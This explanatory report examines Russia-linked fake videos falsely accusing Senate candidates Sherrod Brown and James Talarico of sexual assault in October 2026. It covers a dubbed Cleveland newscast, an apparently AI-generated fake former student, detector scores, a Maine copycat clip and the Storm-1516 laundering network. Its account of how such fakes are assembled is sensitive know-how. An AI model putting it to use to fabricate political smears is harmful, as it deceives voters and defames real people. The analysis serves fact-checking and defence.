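# Russia-linked AI videos targeting Sherrod Brown and James Talarico, October 2026

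## The videos and the Senate races they targeted

In the two weeks before the United States midterm elections of 3 November 2026, two fabricated videos appeared on X with false accusations of sexual assault against Democratic Senate candidates, one against Sherrod Brown in Ohio and the other against James Talarico in Texas. Each video used the identity of a real person, and both of those people said the claims were false. On the evening of 27 October, the Associated Press reported that the videos probably came from Russia. It updated the story on 28 October.

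The Brown video imitates a television news report and shows a photograph of Haya Akbik, a former intern in Brown's office, according to Ali Swenson's AP story *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people*, published by the Atlanta radio station 95.5 WSB (2026). The version that MPR News (2026) ran the next day under the same headline added that the video also shows other former Brown staff members. Akbik told the AP that the claims in her name were "completely made up". In the Talarico video, a young man speaks to the camera and claims to be a former student of Talarico, who taught before entering politics. Almost a week before the AP story, the fact-checking site Lead Stories reported in *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) that the real Zyon Lewis, whose name the video used, said he was not the man in it.

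News outlets had tied the Talarico video to Russia before the AP did. *Russian Group Was Behind AI-Generated Video of Man Falsely Accusing James Talarico* (Austin, 2026) reported the link on 22 October. The next day, *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (YAC News, 2026) named the network that researchers suspected. The AP added the second video and the suggestion that one operation was targeting more than one Senate race.

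### What kind of fakes, and whose

A deepfake is video, image or audio generated or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Press reports used the word loosely for both videos, but it fits the Talarico one better. Hany Farid, a Dartmouth College professor who studies deepfakes, analysed both for the AP and thought that AI had probably generated the Talarico video. He called the Brown video a "fairly low-tech fake", though he found likely signs of AI there too. It uses a synthetic voiceover, in which an AI-generated newsreader's voice is laid over real television news footage. This is easier to make because no face has to move convincingly.

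Farid's analysis covers how the videos were made, which doesn't establish who made them. An American prankster can use an AI video generator, and a foreign intelligence service can fake a news report without one. Attribution is a judgment, given with a stated degree of confidence, about who is behind an operation. For this, the AP relied on Darren Linvill, a media forensics expert at Clemson University, who judged the videos to be likely products of Storm-1516, Microsoft's original label for a Russian network that fabricates scandals, often as videos of supposed witnesses or news reports. Linvill did not claim proof, and the AP kept his hedge in its headline.

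If Linvill is right, the videos belong to an influence operation, an organised and usually covert effort to shape opinion in another country. Attribution is necessary because the source is usually hidden. A government that argues its case on its own television channel is also trying to sway foreigners, but viewers can tell who is behind the message. The Russian Embassy in Washington, which has previously denied interfering in American elections, did not immediately answer the AP's request for comment.

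### Timeline

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 October | Early voting opens in Texas. |
| 20 October | The Talarico video appears on X. |
| 21 October | Lead Stories publishes its fact-check of the Talarico video. |
| 22 October | Press reports link the Talarico video to a Russian group. |
| 26 October | The Brown video appears on X. |
| 27 October | The AP publishes its report on both videos at 8:15 pm Eastern time. |
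| 28 October | The updated AP report runs. A fake clip about another Democrat, Troy Jackson of Maine, appears. |
| 3 November | Election Day. Brown and Talarico both win. |

Both videos appeared during voting. The Talarico video came out one day after the Texas polls opened. In Ohio, early voting had been under way since at least 9 October, the date of a photograph of a voter near Cincinnati that ran with the AP story. The Brown video therefore appeared more than two weeks into the voting and eight days before it ended. This timing limited what a correction could do. The first fact-check of the Talarico video came quickly, after about a day, but a Texan who saw the video on 20 October and voted that afternoon could not change that vote on the 21st. By the time of the AP report, X had removed the original posts and suspended the accounts behind them, but copies were still online.

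### Two seats the Democrats needed

The 2026 midterm elections decided which party would control Congress for the second half of Donald Trump's term. Republicans went in with 53 of the 100 Senate seats. *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances* (Stevenson, 2026) explains that Democrats needed a net gain of four because Vice President JD Vance breaks 50–50 ties. Republicans held both the Ohio and Texas seats, and Trump had carried Ohio by 11.2 percentage points in 2024. To win a majority, Democrats therefore had to win in places where they had recently been losing.

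The Ohio race was a special election in November 2026 for the last two years of the Senate term that Vance had won in 2022 and left to become vice president. Mike DeWine, the state's Republican governor, had appointed Jon Husted, the lieutenant governor and a former secretary of state, to the seat in January 2025. Brown was at least as well known in Ohio, having served three terms in the Senate from 2007 until he lost to the Republican Bernie Moreno in 2024. He lost by 3.6 points, while Trump won the state by a much larger margin. That result helped persuade Democrats that Brown could win where a newer candidate might not.

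David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, told Stevenson before the vote that this was potentially "the most important Senate race in the country". Stevenson, citing the *Columbus Dispatch*, reports that advertising spending totaled more than $500 million, making the race one of the most expensive Senate contests in the country.

Texas was the harder race for Democrats. No Democrat had won a Senate seat there since Lloyd Bentsen in 1988, according to *James Talarico beats Ken Paxton in Texas Democratic breakthrough* (Radcliffe, 2026). Talarico, a 37-year-old state representative from the Austin area, had built a national following as a progressive Christian who often quotes Scripture. Voters also knew him partly as a former teacher, and a false story from a supposed former student targeted that part of his biography.

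His opponent, Ken Paxton, was the state's attorney general and one of Trump's most loyal supporters. Paxton had beaten the four-term incumbent, John Cornyn, for the Republican nomination. Fortune (2026) reported that the party's Senate leaders had backed Cornyn because they thought he would be the stronger candidate in November. Paxton had a long record of legal trouble. The Texas House impeached him in 2023 over allegations that he had misused his office to help a developer; he denied wrongdoing, and the state Senate acquitted him.

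The Texas seat, which Republicans would normally have held easily, became competitive and drew a lot of advertising money. In one of the releases collected under *2026 Elections* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University in Connecticut that tracks political advertising, put spending on Texas Senate ads at over $112 million between 8 and 27 September. That was more than a fifth of what all sides spent on Senate races nationwide in those weeks. Paxton's own campaign paid for almost none of it, and outside groups accounted for 82.5 percent of the total.

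The people behind the videos did not explain why they chose these two candidates, but the Senate seat count makes the choice easy enough to understand. Both men won, and Democrats gained a net four seats to take the Senate with a majority of at least 51 to 49, as Scripps News reported in *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026). On that night's count, a loss in either Ohio or Texas would have left the chamber tied, and Vance could have broken the tie for the Republicans.

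### AI attack ads with a sponsor's name on them

By then, voters in both states had seen plenty of AI-generated political content from American sources, and Talarico had been a target for months. In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the party's campaign organisation for Senate races, released an 85-second ad in which a lifelike fake Talarico talks into the camera. Dale reports in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate* that the figure reads excerpts from posts the real Talarico wrote years earlier and adds admiring remarks about them that there is no evidence he ever made. By 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project had counted 220 AI-generated political ads, on which sponsors had spent $137 million, a figure that Raw Story's *‘Want some crack?’* (2026) takes from Axios. The NRSC ad and the October videos use some of the same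 technology, but the ad had a label and a declared sponsor. Dale could therefore ask the NRSC to defend it, which the committee's communications director did, and voters could discount it as they would any attack from a rival party. The October videos came from a hidden source and attributed their accusations to private people who had no part in the campaign. Their central claim was also entirely made up, while the NRSC ad was based partly on things Talarico had written.

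The words "AI GENERATED" stay on screen for almost all of the NRSC ad, but for most of that time they are small, faint and in a bottom corner. Farid, whom Dale also consulted, said that he missed them on first viewing. Even so, the NRSC disclosed more than most. In *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project reported on 4 September that 69 percent of the 164 AI ads it had found by then had no disclaimer about AI. It regards its totals as an undercount because it finds ads through news reports, disclaimers and its coders' own viewing, all of which can miss a well-made AI ad with no label. Sponsors on the Republican side accounted for 80 percent of the 164 ads and Democratic sponsors for 11 percent.

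Several of the ads went well beyond showing a candidate reading his old posts aloud. Paxton's campaign used AI to show Talarico defacing a Bible, which never happened. A Trump-aligned group called Citizens for Sanity made an ad in which he sings in a dress, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections*. By late October, a Texan scrolling through X could easily have come across several fake videos of Talarico, all from American sponsors. It is hard to say whether this made people more suspicious of the Russian-linked video or more used to such videos.

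No federal statute specifically covers AI-generated political ads. According to Raw Story, four states ban certain uses of deepfakes in campaigns and 27 others require some form of disclosure. Texas has one of the stricter laws. Since 2019 it has been a misdemeanour there, with a maximum jail term of one year, to make a deepfake video and get it published in the 30 days before an election, if the maker means to deceive people and either hurt a candidate or sway the result. The NRSC released its ad in March, well before that window opened for the general election. The video of the supposed former student appeared 14 days before the vote, within the window, and seems to be the kind of video the legislators had in mind. But a Texas prosecutor would first have to identify its maker and then take that person into custody.

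## The fake Cleveland newscast about Sherrod Brown

The Brown video lasts one minute and looks like a report from WOIO, the Cleveland television station that broadcasts as 19 News. It falsely claims that former members of Brown's staff had accused him of sexual assault. *FAKE Cleveland 19 Report 'Four Former Staffers Have Accused Sherrod Brown'* (2026), a Lead Stories fact-check, gives the most detailed account of how the video was made and compares it with the genuine broadcast its images came from.

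WOIO posted that broadcast on its YouTube channel on 21 October, so anyone could have copied it. The item was about an attack ad that Republican Vivek Ramaswamy's campaign had released in the race for governor of Ohio. In the ad, the estranged mother of his Democratic opponent, Amy Acton, accuses her daughter of lying about her past (Cuno-Booth, 2026, *Controversial Ohio Ad Calls Acton a ‘Liar,’ But Records Back Her Account*). Records support Acton's account of her childhood. The WOIO anchor introduces the story, tells viewers that Ramaswamy is taking responsibility for the ad, and hands over to a colleague in the newsroom.

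The fake starts with the same footage of the same anchor, and the two versions then part ways in the middle of a sentence.

| Part of the clip | Broadcast of 21 October | Fake |
|---|---|---|
| Opening words | "Also breaking now, we're learning more about the" | The same eight words |
| Rest of the sentence | The attack ad against Acton | The false allegation against Brown |
| What follows | A reporter takes over live from the newsroom | A synthetic voice reads the rest of the script, and photographs of former Brown staff appear |
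| Lower right corner | Time and temperature | The same time and temperature |

The break comes after "we're learning more about the", a phrase that can introduce almost any news story, so the makers could keep the anchor's opening and attach a different subject. The fake voice speaks at about 170 words a minute, so the shared opening lasts a little under three seconds.

Lead Stories does not determine whether those eight words are the anchor's recorded voice or a synthetic copy. Keeping the recording would make her lips match the sound perfectly as viewers decide what kind of video they are watching, but her voice might then change audibly mid-sentence. Using a synthetic voice from the first word would avoid that change but make her lip movements slightly worse.

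The on-screen clock and temperature are the best evidence of where the footage came from. The station adds both before it broadcasts, so anyone who copies the footage copies them too. Two separate newscasts could share a presenter and a studio, but they would be unlikely to show the same minute and the same temperature. The match also means that the video's makers cannot have edited the footage before 21 October, five days before the video appeared on X. Viewers could not work out the date from a time and a temperature, so the old footage could pass for that day's news.

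Lead Stories also found no matching story on WOIO's website and no coverage of such allegations in searches of Google News and Yahoo News. This lack of coverage is much stronger evidence that the clip is fake than it would be if the race were obscure, because reporters from all over the country were covering it and would hardly have ignored a local station's report of this kind.

### Why this is cheap to make and hard to spot

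A video program that generates a convincing newscast from nothing has to produce a face, a studio, readable on-screen text and a mouth that matches the words, and keep them all steady from frame to frame. The Brown clip took nearly all of this from WOIO, so making it required only a copy of a public YouTube video, a script, some photographs, a text-to-speech program and ordinary editing software. Nobody has published a cost estimate, but one person with these tools could probably make the clip in an afternoon.

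The photographs of the supposed accusers also help hide that the anchor's lips stop matching the audio once the script departs from what she really said. The longer she stays on screen, the more likely viewers are to notice. Television news often cuts to pictures while the presenter keeps talking, so the switch looks normal. Lead Stories places the anchor footage in the opening seconds of the clip, so for most of the minute the makers only had to supply a voice.

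In August, Veltman (2026) reported in *Are you sure that Kimmel clip was real?* that fakes of late-night hosts such as Jimmy Kimmel and Jon Stewart are easier to create than other kinds of deepfakes. Like these hosts, a news anchor faces the camera, sits in a familiar set and leaves many hours of clear speech online. Voice-cloning software can use recordings of that speech to imitate her voice. It is still unknown whether the makers of the Brown clip cloned the anchor's voice or picked a stock one.

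Fake videos of news anchors were popular well before this election. Poynter, a journalism institute, highlighted reporting by Alexandra S. Levine of Forbes on altered or AI-generated videos of broadcasters including Anderson Cooper of CNN and Margaret Brennan of CBS. Levine found that many of them drew more viewers than genuine clips on the news organisations' own accounts. One altered video of Brennan got more than 300,000 likes on TikTok. The makers of the Brown clip chose a local presenter instead. A Cleveland station is a believable place for a story about an Ohio politician to break, and people elsewhere who saw the clip on X would not know how its anchor normally sounds.

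The Brown clip used footage of a real studio, so a viewer who inspected the set, lighting and on-screen graphics would have found nothing wrong, and might have trusted the clip more as a result. Most advice on spotting AI video is to look for visual flaws such as odd hands, garbled lettering and faces that change shape, which doesn't help with real footage. It can help with AI-generated newscasts, such as the supposed broadcast about JD Vance in Ohio that Lead Stories debunked in *FAKE Breaking News Video Titled 'Sad News'* (2026), a month before the Brown clip.

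In July, KGOU's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reported that even Farid had stopped trusting his own eyes. Chatbots are not a good substitute. NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sources, gave three leading chatbots videos made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and they failed to recognise the videos as AI-generated in 78 to 95 percent of the prompts. A viewer who doubted the Brown clip would have done better to check WOIO's website, which takes a minute and doesn't require judging the footage.

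### What a score of 88.4 percent means

Lead Stories uploaded a nine-second excerpt from the start of the fake newscast to Hive Moderation, an online service that checks material for signs of AI. The service rated the excerpt 88.4 percent likely to contain AI-generated speech.

The tool is a classifier. Developers train it on many recordings, each labeled as human or synthetic speech. Training adjusts the program to separate the two groups as well as possible, often using small regularities in the sound that a listener would not notice. When a user uploads a new recording, the program returns a higher number the more closely the recording resembles the synthetic examples.

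The score of 88.4 percent means odds of nearly eight to one that the voice is synthetic, but only if the tool is well calibrated, so that about 88 in 100 recordings with scores near 88 percent contain synthetic speech. A classifier can be well calibrated on clean studio recordings and much less so on audio that a social media site has compressed. Lead Stories gives no error rate for audio like this.

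The strength of a high score as evidence also depends on how common fakes are among the clips tested. Suppose a detector flags 90 percent of synthetic voices and wrongly flags 5 percent of real ones. In 1,000 ordinary news clips, 10 of them fake, it would flag 9 fakes and about 50 genuine clips, so a flagged clip would have only about a 15 percent chance of being fake. If a fact-checker ran the same detector on 1,000 clips that already looked suspicious, half of them fake, it would flag 450 fakes and 25 genuine clips, and a flagged clip would have about a 95 percent chance of being fake.

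The Brown clip was already highly suspicious when Lead Stories tested it. Comparing it with the original broadcast is enough to show that someone replaced the sound, regardless of Hive's score. The comparison can't show how they made the new sound. A human voice actor could have read the script, but the score is evidence that a program did.

The 88.4 percent score applies to the excerpt as a whole and is not the share of words that are synthetic. If the makers kept the anchor's real voice for the eight words shared with the real broadcast, nearly a third of the nine seconds is genuine speech, which might have lowered the score. Lead Stories reports only the test of the opening. A test of the remaining 51 seconds would have been informative because that part of the script has no counterpart in the real broadcast.

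Like Farid's analysis, a detection score cannot show who made a recording. It also cannot show whether the content is true, since a broadcaster could use a synthetic voice to read an accurate bulletin. The evidence that the allegation against Brown is false has little to do with audio analysis and starts with Akbik's own denial.

### The same method in Maine

Two days after the Brown video, a similar clip appeared about Troy Jackson, the Democrat challenging Republican Senator Susan Collins in Maine. It imitates a report by WABI-TV in Bangor and falsely claims that Jackson threatened members of his staff. Lead Stories' *FAKE WABI-TV 5 Video Falsely Claims Troy Jackson Threatened To Cut Staff* (2026) this time gives separate Hive results for sound and picture, 99.1 percent for AI-generated speech and 12.3 percent for AI-generated video.

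The gap between the two scores is more informative than either score alone. If a video generator had produced the whole clip, both scores should be high. A genuine news report should score low on both, and so should a video of an actor telling lies, because the picture and voice would be real even if the story was false. If someone had laid a synthetic voice over real footage, the speech score should be very high and the video score low.

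Another possible explanation for the 12.3 percent is that the tool missed something. Detectors tend to do worse on the output of generators that were not in their training data, and a small change, such as a redrawn mouth, might have little effect on the score for a whole video. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of real pictures than it looks.

WABI's response fits the simpler explanation. Kim Petry, the station's general manager, told Lead Stories that the video was fabricated, "appears to use a synthetic voice" and "was not produced, aired, or authorized by WABI". A station knows what it has broadcast, so this statement is better evidence of whether the report was genuine than any detection score. Petry mentioned only the voice as synthetic and did not identify an earlier WABI programme as the source of the footage, so the origin of the pictures remains unsettled.

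YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) goes further and describes both clips as genuine local broadcasts with new words dubbed over them. It also reports that both stations called the claims false. YAC News is a partisan site with an anonymous byline, and neither it nor Lead Stories identifies the original broadcast for the Jackson clip. The Brown clip is better documented because anyone can play the WOIO broadcast next to the fake and hear where they differ. The conclusion that the pictures in the Jackson clip are real depends on the two Hive scores, Petry's comments about the voice and the clip's resemblance to the Brown clip.

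Lead Stories ran the Jackson video through the tool but tested only nine seconds of the Brown video, and that excerpt may contain some real speech. This difference in material could account for the entire gap between the speech scores, 99.1 percent for Jackson and 88.4 percent for Brown, so the scores don't show that the Jackson clip is more artificial.

The second clip also shows that the method is easy to reuse in another race. To move from Brown's race in Ohio to Jackson's in Maine, a forger has to find footage from another local station and write another script, but can use the same voice software and editing.

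### How far "AI-made" fits

AI probably either generated or manipulated the Brown and Talarico videos, according to the AP's summary of Farid's analysis. Generating a video means having a program create the pictures and sound, while manipulating one means changing part of a real recording. "Manipulated" fits the Brown video much better, since MPR News, using the AP's words, says it appears "to include some AI manipulation". The AP reported Farid's conclusions without the measurements behind them, but they agree with what Lead Stories found by comparing the broadcasts.

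The voice is the only part of the video for which anyone has published evidence of AI. WOIO recorded the footage of the anchor and the studio, and the clock and temperature came from the station's own graphics system. The former staff members are real people, and the AP treats the pictures of them as real photographs that the video's makers misused. Joining these pieces takes only ordinary video editing. Whoever wrote the script may have used a chatbot, but there is no evidence either way.

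Farid's phrase "fairly low-tech fake" describes this well, and he has used almost the same words before, about a doctored video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, that spread among some conservatives online in 2019. Someone had stretched about eight seconds of her speech to eleven and adjusted the pitch, so that she seemed to slur her words. In an interview carried by NPR Illinois, Farid called the video "a pretty low-tech fake", referring to how it was made, but said the result was "quite effective".

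The Pelosi video required no AI, and a forger could also have made the Brown clip without it by paying a voice actor to read the script. Farid told CBS News he believed that a 2024 video falsely accusing Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, of sexual assault was a "cheap fake", in which a man impersonated somebody else without the use of AI. A performer costs money, takes time to find and may later talk about the job. A synthetic voice avoids these drawbacks, and its user can change a sentence and have a new recording within seconds.

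AI made the Brown clip cheaper and quicker to produce, but its credibility came mostly from WOIO's real footage. The Jackson clip scored only 12.3 percent for AI-generated video, so an automatic filter that checked only the images would probably have missed it. The filter would also have to check the sound, and even that would fail if the forger went back to hiring a person to read the script.

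## The fake former student of James Talarico

The Talarico video features a fake former student instead of a newscast. On 20 October the X account @Zyon_Lewis_5 posted two clips together in which a young man faces the camera and falsely accuses Talarico of sexually assaulting him when he was a pupil. Most news reports treat the clips as one video. The account used the name of Zyon Lewis, a real former student of Talarico's, who told Lead Stories that he is not the man on screen. An AI program probably generated the face and voice.

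The AP, in the story that MPR News ran, described the format as a "direct-to-camera confessional", which gives a sceptical viewer less to check than a newscast does. A viewer could look for the Brown story on WOIO's website, but there is no earlier coverage to find when someone first makes an accusation on their own account. Lead Stories searched Google News and Yahoo News for the Talarico claim too and found no matching reports from established outlets, but a genuine accuser's first post would have produced the same result for at least a few hours. Shalev (2026), in the newsletter article *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico*, adds that the San Antonio police have no report of such an assault, but this is also weak evidence because many victims of sexual assault never go to the police. The quickest way to settle the matter was to find the real Lewis and ask him.

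### True details around a false story

Talarico taught English and language arts at Rhodes Middle School in San Antonio from 2011 to 2013. These details were easy to find. PolitiFact's *James Talarico*, a short candidate profile, describes him as a former public school teacher, and Lead Stories cites a January 2026 *Texas Tribune* article for his time at Rhodes. The false post named the correct school and subject and dated the invented assault to 2012, when he was teaching there.

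Finding a pupil from those years takes more work. It is still unknown how the video's makers found Lewis. He thinks someone took "pictures and posts" from his Facebook account and used them to make the video. The X account's name supports this because it matches his Facebook username, including the 5 at the end, which someone who had found his name in an old yearbook would have had no particular reason to add. The only difference is that the X name has underscores in place of full stops, which X does not allow in usernames.

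Darren Linvill, the Clemson researcher, gave a similar account to Jeff Cercone of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, saying that the video's makers had generated it to look like a real man with an account on another platform. Cercone's fact-check of 22 October gave the claim PolitiFact's lowest rating, "Pants on Fire". Ravitch (2026) reprinted the fact-check in *Politifact Rates Video Attacking Talarico as a Pedophile to be AI Fake*.

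Lewis's Facebook pictures could have shown the video's makers what he looks like as an adult, which a generator needs and a school photograph from 2012 would not provide. Posts can also show where somebody lives, how they write and perhaps where they went to school. A viewer who doubted the X account and looked Lewis up would have found a real man of about the right age, with a face like the one in the clips, and for most people that would be a reason to believe the video.

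Naming the correct school should not have made the story much more credible. A detail helps to separate a true story from a false one only if a liar is less likely to get it right. A real former student would nearly always name the correct school, but so would a forger who had read one profile of Talarico, so checking the school catches mainly careless forgers. The same goes for the subject, the year and even the existence of Lewis. Sellers (2026), in *Russian Propaganda Operation Hits Talarico with Fake Sex Abuse Video*, notes that the supposed witness's link to the school was true. Confirming that link gave viewers almost no evidence about the invented parts of the story, because the makers could have copied it from public sources.

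Shalev says that the man in the video speaks of his sixth-grade teacher, but Lewis remembers having Talarico in fifth grade, in 2011 and 2012. Lewis may have misremembered, since Texas middle schools usually start with sixth grade. Either way, he confirms that Talarico taught him.

### An account opened in September

According to Shalev, someone set up the X account in September with Lewis's name and photo, then waited a month before using it. Sellers also dates the account to September. Both are newsletter commentators, but the month is fairly secure because it also appears in X's own records. NewsGuard reported, according to Cercone, that X listed the account as created in September, with Romania as the country of signup.

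The exact day in September when the account was opened is not public. The account was between 20 and 49 days old when the clips appeared, so "a month" is a fair approximation.

The account was opened in September, but it may not have been in Lewis's name from the beginning, because X lets users change their display name, picture and handle at any time. Someone running several spare accounts could have opened this one for no particular purpose and renamed it on the morning of 20 October. Shalev's claim that the account used the stolen identity from the start is plausible, but confirming it would require evidence of how the account looked in September, such as an archived copy of its page.

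The Romanian signup is poor evidence of where the account's operator was. The summary at the top of Cercone's article says that the account "is based in Romania", but the body says, more carefully, that Romania was the signup country. Anyone can appear to be in another country by routing their connection through a server there, using a service that costs a few dollars a month. The signup record does make the account look odd for a man who went to school in San Antonio.

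There are ordinary reasons to open an account a few weeks before using it. Users are likely to be suspicious of a day-old profile, and platforms often restrict brand-new accounts because spammers rely on them.

If the account was meant for Lewis from the start, the people behind it had settled on their story at least 20 days before they used it. The Brown video was produced much faster and appeared on X within five days of the broadcast it copied. A false witness takes more preparation, because somebody has to choose the person, collect the pictures and have an account ready in the right name.

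### Frozen shoulders and a flat voice

Lead Stories ran both clips through Hive Moderation, the detection service it also used for the Brown and Jackson videos. The first clip scored 99.1 percent and the second 99.8 percent, both under the label "Likely to be AI-Generated Image", so these scores apply to the images. Lead Stories says the tool also classified the voice as AI-generated but gives no score for it.

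The main forensic difference between the Talarico clips and the dubbed newscasts is in their picture scores. The pictures in the Talarico clips scored above 99 percent, which suggests that a program generated the man on screen. The pictures in the Jackson clip scored only 12.3 percent.

Taken at face value, the two scores mean odds of about 110 to one and 499 to one, but multiplying them to get 55,000 to one would be a mistake. The same people presumably made both clips with the same program, perhaps from the same photograph, so anything that misled the detector about one clip would probably mislead it about the other. The second score therefore adds little to the first. Such tools also warrant caution in general, because a NewsGuard audit found that leading AI image detectors often declare authentic content fake.

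Visible and audible flaws also suggest that the video is fake. According to Lead Stories, the man's lips and face do not fully match the sound, and his blinking, eye movements and expressions look artificial. His body and the background stay unusually still. His voice is monotone and sounds synthetic.

Most of these flaws fit a common way of making a talking figure, in which a program animates a single photograph so that the mouth follows a voice recording. A photograph doesn't show how the person moves, so the program has to generate all of the motion. It mostly animates the mouth and eyes, where viewers look, and the shoulders and the wall behind them can stay almost frozen. This method would also fit Lewis's guess about his Facebook pictures. A face swap, in which software lays one person's face over an actor's in real footage, would fit less well, because the actor's body would still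 move naturally. But people sometimes sit very still when they record themselves, and neither the program nor the source photograph is publicly known.

If the detector was wrong and the clips are ordinary camera footage, the man in them is either Lewis or someone pretending to be him. Lewis says it is not him. An impersonator's lips would match his own voice, but the lip movement in the clips is poor. The high picture scores also count against an impersonator, and they are a different kind of evidence because they come from a classifier rather than a viewer.

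Farid said the video was "likely" a deepfake and "consistent with previous disinformation campaigns released close to Election Day". Graphika, a company that tracks influence operations, called the clips "very likely" deepfakes on 21 October, according to YAC News. Nobody who examined the clips has publicly argued that they show a human performer.

The clips were well short of what AI could do by then. In March, Dale wrote about the Senate Republicans' labelled ad with a fake Talarico, quoting an assessment that the face and voice were "very good" and the ad was "hyper-realistic" apart from a slight mismatch between sound and picture. The makers of the fake Lewis may have had only a handful of photographs to work from, rather than the hours of public footage and speech available for a politician.

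The clips also needed less realism than a fake of Talarico would have. Many Texas voters know how Talarico looks and sounds, and would notice if his voice were wrong. Hardly any of them had met Lewis, so the voice in the clips did not have to resemble his, and the face only had to look like a profile picture. A stiff manner and a flat tone might even pass for nerves in someone who seems to be describing an assault. Lewis and his friends and family were best able to spot the fake, but they were a tiny part of the audience.

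### The 2024 video about Tim Walz

Sellers quotes Linvill as saying of the plot, "The story is recycled". In October 2024, a similar video targeted Tim Walz, the governor of Minnesota and also a former schoolteacher. In it, a man calling himself Matthew Metro falsely accused Walz of sexually assaulting him at school. According to CBS News' *Russian disinformation groups promoting false claims about Gov. Tim Walz, experts say*, the *Washington Post* and the news agency AFP established that a Matthew Metro had attended the school but was not the man in the video.

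| | Walz video | Talarico video |
|---|---|---|
| Date posted | 16 October 2024, 20 days before the election | 20 October 2026, 14 days before the election |
| Stolen identity | Matthew Metro, formerly of Mankato West High School | Zyon Lewis, formerly of Rhodes Middle School |
| Real person's connection to the candidate | Says he never met Walz | Talarico taught him |
| Year of the invented assault | 1997 | 2012 |
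| Who or what is on screen | A man impersonating Metro | A figure that AI probably generated |

A post of the Walz video by an account that promotes the QAnon conspiracy theory had more than 4.3 million views before it disappeared, according to Michigan Public's *U.S. intel officials say Russia is behind attempts to smear Tim Walz* (2024), citing *Wired*. On 22 October 2024, six days after the video appeared, an official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence told reporters that it showed "several indicators of manipulation". The official described "staged direct-to-camera videos" as a tactic of Russian influence actors.

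The manipulation did not necessarily involve AI. Farid thought at the time that a real person was playing Metro, and Linvill told PolitiFact in 2026 that the network had used a paid actor from West Africa.

Another false claim about Walz that month shows why a forger would want a real pupil's name. On 5 October 2024 an anonymous man with an altered voice appeared in a livestream on the video site Rumble. He claimed to have come to Minnesota from Kazakhstan on an exchange programme in 2004 and falsely accused Walz of abusing him. The State Department and the programme told CBS News that they had no record of any such student from Kazakhstan in Mankato schools between 2000 and 2020. The interviewer said there were documents supporting the story, but CBS found that the birth date on the visa did not match the man's stated age and that the certificate had the wrong logo. Details such as a misplaced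 comma in the date discredited screenshots of supposed emails from another accuser, which researchers have not linked to Russia.

Every extra document gave fact-checkers something else to test. The Metro video, which came 11 days after the livestream, had no documents, and its supposed witness had the name of a real former student of the school. But the real Metro said he had never met Walz, so a reporter who looked into his schooldays might have noticed that the two had no connection. The Talarico video took the same approach and improved on it, because Lewis really had been in Talarico's class.

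Using a real person made the video easier to disprove, because he could contradict it. Lewis spoke to Lead Stories the day after the post went up. If the makers had invented a pupil, it might have taken a search of school records to show that he did not exist. But a real identity looked more convincing in the first few hours, and with people already voting in Texas, choosing one may have made sense to the makers.

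Replacing the actor with a generated figure also made the fake harder to expose by comparing faces, but easier to expose with software. Anybody who found a recent photograph of the real Metro could see that the actor in the video was someone else. A generated likeness removes most of that risk. But an AI detector can flag a generated figure, whereas it would correctly find nothing wrong with a real actor, who blinks, breathes and moves like a person.

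After the 2024 election, Paul Barrett of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights told PolitiFact that generative AI had turned out "not to be necessary to mislead voters". The Walz video is a good example, and the Talarico video is consistent with his claim, since an actor could also have delivered its script. AI let the makers create a likeness of Lewis without finding a lookalike. They still had to choose a former teacher, research his career and identify one of his former students.

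## What Storm-1516 is and how it works

Researchers suspect the Storm-1516 network of making the Talarico and Brown videos. By then, it had been producing false witnesses since August 2023. Darren Linvill and his Clemson colleague Patrick Warren noticed it late that year, and their paper *Infektion's Evolution* (2023) tied at least twelve invented stories to a single Russia-linked campaign.

Microsoft named the campaign in 2024. The company labels emerging groups with the word "Storm" and a four-digit number (Tuquero, *Russian influence operations intensified ahead of Election Day*, 2024), so the label doesn't identify who is behind it. Since March 2025 Microsoft has called the group Neva Flood, presumably after the river that runs through St Petersburg.

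In May 2025 VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, published a detailed study of the network. The full report, issued by its parent body, the SGDSN, lists 77 operations between August 2023 and 5 March 2025. Of these, 35 attacked Ukraine, its leaders or people close to them, and at least 20 concerned elections in Europe or the United States. The list includes 52 operations up to 3 October 2024, and Clemson's count on that date was also at least 52, according to Tuquero. The match gives some support to both counts, but they are not fully independent because VIGINUM used Clemson's archive for some of the videos.

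### How a story travels

The network relies on narrative laundering, passing a false story through a chain of outlets and accounts until its origin is hidden and it looks credible. Linvill and Warren divide the process into placement, layering and integration, terms borrowed from the study of money laundering. VIGINUM describes slightly different stages, in which the operators plant a story, get news sites to republish it, and then amplify it through accounts with large followings.

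One story from autumn 2023 went through every stage in about a week. It falsely claimed that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had spent $1.1 million at Cartier in New York. Linvill and Warren reconstructed its spread almost day by day.

| Date (2023) | What happened | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September | A YouTube account with no other videos posts a woman posing as a former Cartier intern. | Planting |
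| 2 October | A news site in Burkina Faso runs the story, and at least four other African sites follow within hours. | Republication |
| 3 October | DC Weekly, a fake Washington news site, carries it. A new X account pastes it into replies to right-leaning influencers. | Republication and amplification |
| 4 October | One of those influencers posts it and gets nearly 750,000 views. Russian news sites pick it up. | Amplification |
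| 5 October | The Russian broadcaster RT and the Russian Embassy in London point to a Nigerian newspaper's version. | Amplification |
| 7 October | The Italian news site Open reports that the woman lives in St Petersburg and never worked for Cartier. | Exposure |

The Nigerian newspaper *The Nation* listed the article among its sponsored content, but readers who followed a link from social media would not have seen that. Russian outlets then cited *The Nation* as their source. If Russians made the video, as the woman's home city suggests, Russian media were presenting a Russian invention as African journalism. All the African versions relied on the same video as their only evidence, so a reader who found the story in five newspapers had no more reason to believe it than one who had seen only the video.

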